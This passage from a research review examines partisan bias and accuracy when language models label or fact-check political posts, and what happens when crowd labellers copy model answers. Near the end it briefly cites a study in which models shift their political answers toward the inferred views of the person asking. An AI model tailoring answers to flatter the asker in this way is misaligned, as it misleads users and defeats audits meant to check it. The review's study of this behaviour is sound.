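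Other comparisons still suggest that the models relied more on the party's name than the human coders did. When the Freedom Party's name was added to a statement that already seemed negative, the models called it negative almost 100% of the time, compared with 80% for the human coders. When the Social Democrats' name was added, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative, whereas the human coders changed similar shares to positive and to negative.

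Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove the effect. But Vallejo Vera and Driggers found no systematic difference between parties on 200 statements about mostly less divisive subjects. A platform can remove names before the model labels a post, though the wording may still reveal the author's side.

Neither experiment measured accuracy. A party name can clarify an ambiguous sentence, and without reference labels we can't tell how often it helped or misled.

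In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy by asking models whether politicians' statements were true.

| Llama 2 70B | Democrats' statements | Republicans' statements | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party not given | 48.2% | 60.2% | −12 points |
| Party given | 73.9% | 57.1% | +17 points |

Naming the party reversed the gap. The model may have become better at judging Democrats' statements, or just more likely to call them true in a set where many were true. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

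More recent experiments vary the stated source of a text but measure the model's approval of it. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), the model gpt-oss-20b played Spanish citizens reading posts under different party leaders' names. Except on corruption, a rival's name lowered support for a post, while the name of the ideologically closest leader made little or no difference. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the author's nationality. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes one case from that research, in which agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". A model that reacts this way might also mislabel posts, but agreeing with a statement and labelling it correctly are different tasks.

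### How accurate models are on each side's texts

Few studies report language models' errors by political side, and their results don't all agree. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) compares four models' labels with human ones for each party. When estimating how often a party supported or opposed solidarity with migrants, the models made larger and more consistent errors for two left-wing parties, the Greens and Die Linke. For the centre-right CDU/CSU and the far-right AfD, the errors were smaller or differed in direction between models. But the human annotators found only three statements opposing solidarity from the Greens and two from Die Linke, so the models' accuracy on such statements is very uncertain for both parties.

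*Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three open models on tweets about abortion, 67.5% of which opposed it. Mistral and Qwen each labelled 43.9% of the tweets as opposed, and Zephyr labelled 27.9%, so Mistral and Qwen missed at least 35% of the opposing tweets and Zephyr at least 59%. Asking Mistral to reason step by step raised its figure to 53.9%. The models mostly mislabelled tweets as having no stance. This looks like a bias against recognising a conservative position, but it could also be a tendency to avoid assigning any strong position, which would affect opponents most because they wrote most of the tweets. Testing the models on tweets mostly written by supporters of abortion rights would help to separate the two explanations.

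*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) reports how often GPT rejected false claims about different German parties. When GPT had strong, correct knowledge of the subject, it rejected 56.9% of false claims about the AfD and 51.6% of those about Die Linke, the two highest rates. It also tended to reject false claims about the AfD when its knowledge was weak, which suggests a lower threshold for rejecting claims about that party as well as better knowledge. These rates cover only false claims, so they don't show how often GPT would reject true ones.

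Other studies report how often models flag content, without checking the accuracy of the flags separately for each side. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) tested how models with left-wing or right-wing personas detect hate speech. With a left-wing persona, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 57% of the content aimed at right-wingers, compared with 43% with a right-wing persona. Two larger models did the opposite, flagging more attacks on their persona's own side. A platform that tells a model to answer as a typical conservative or liberal may therefore introduce the same defensiveness it was trying to balance out.

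Much of the remaining evidence consists of averages:

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues (2026), cited by Wack and Warren | Grok-3's agreement with a fact-checker on 188 posts | 57.9%, against 59.3% among fact-checkers |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 15 models on over 6,000 PolitiFact claims | Low scores without curated evidence |
| *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* | 13 models, three trained coders and 165 crowd workers | Recent models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other |

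The figure that Wack and Warren cite for Grok is based on 188 posts, too few to compare the two sides precisely, so there could still be a large gap. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues raised the best score from under 0.3 to 0.90, on a scale from 0 to 1, by giving models summaries of PolitiFact articles. But the summaries contained PolitiFact's verdicts, so the models mainly had to find the right answer and copy it. The models that searched the web cited sources with mostly liberal audiences. This might affect their judgements of the two sides' claims differently, but the citations alone aren't enough to tell.

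A labeller that treats both sides identically can also be less accurate on one of them if one side makes more true claims than the other. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini recognised 92.3% of false or mostly false PolitiFact claims but only 52.2% of true or mostly true ones. It would therefore score lower on whichever side made more true claims, as would a crowd that recognises falsehoods better than truths.

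*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which draws on replications of 14 political science papers, adds that the same texts are difficult for models and people. If liberals or conservatives post more of those texts than the other group, replacing the crowd with a model will leave much of the accuracy gap. A clearer definition might narrow it more, since it reduced disagreement among people and among the more capable models.

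Models' stated opinions are a poor substitute for any of these measurements. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) found that models' answers to a German voting quiz favoured left-leaning parties, especially in larger models, but a model can prefer a party's policies and still label its posts correctly. The opinions are also unstable. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), every model's answers moved towards Republican ones as the person asking appeared more conservative.

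### When paid labellers use language models

Some platforms may already be paying people for labels that language models produced. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) recorded copying and pasting by 250 Americans who took a survey about drones in July and August 2025. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk of using a language model. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites earlier estimates that 30–40% of crowd workers used language models for writing tasks and that 34% of Prolific participants reported using them.

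The new estimate may not apply to labelling, because it measures the use of language models for written answers, and labellers usually just click yes or no. People suspected of using a model also did worse on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67% correct, against 91% for the others) that current chatbots answered correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people use a model for the writing and click through the rest carelessly.

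When labellers copy a model's answers, their errors are no longer independent. Suppose three labellers and the model are each right 80% of the time. If the labellers work alone, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If each has an 83.7% chance of copying the same model, at least two will usually give its answer, and the majority's accuracy falls to 80.7%, barely better than one person's. If the chance of copying is 8%, as on Prolific, the majority's accuracy is 89.4%.

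Copying answers from a language model also undermines politically balanced panels. If a Democrat and a Republican both submit the same model's answer, the panel contains only the model's opinion, and any error the model makes more often on one side's posts passes uncorrected into the final label.
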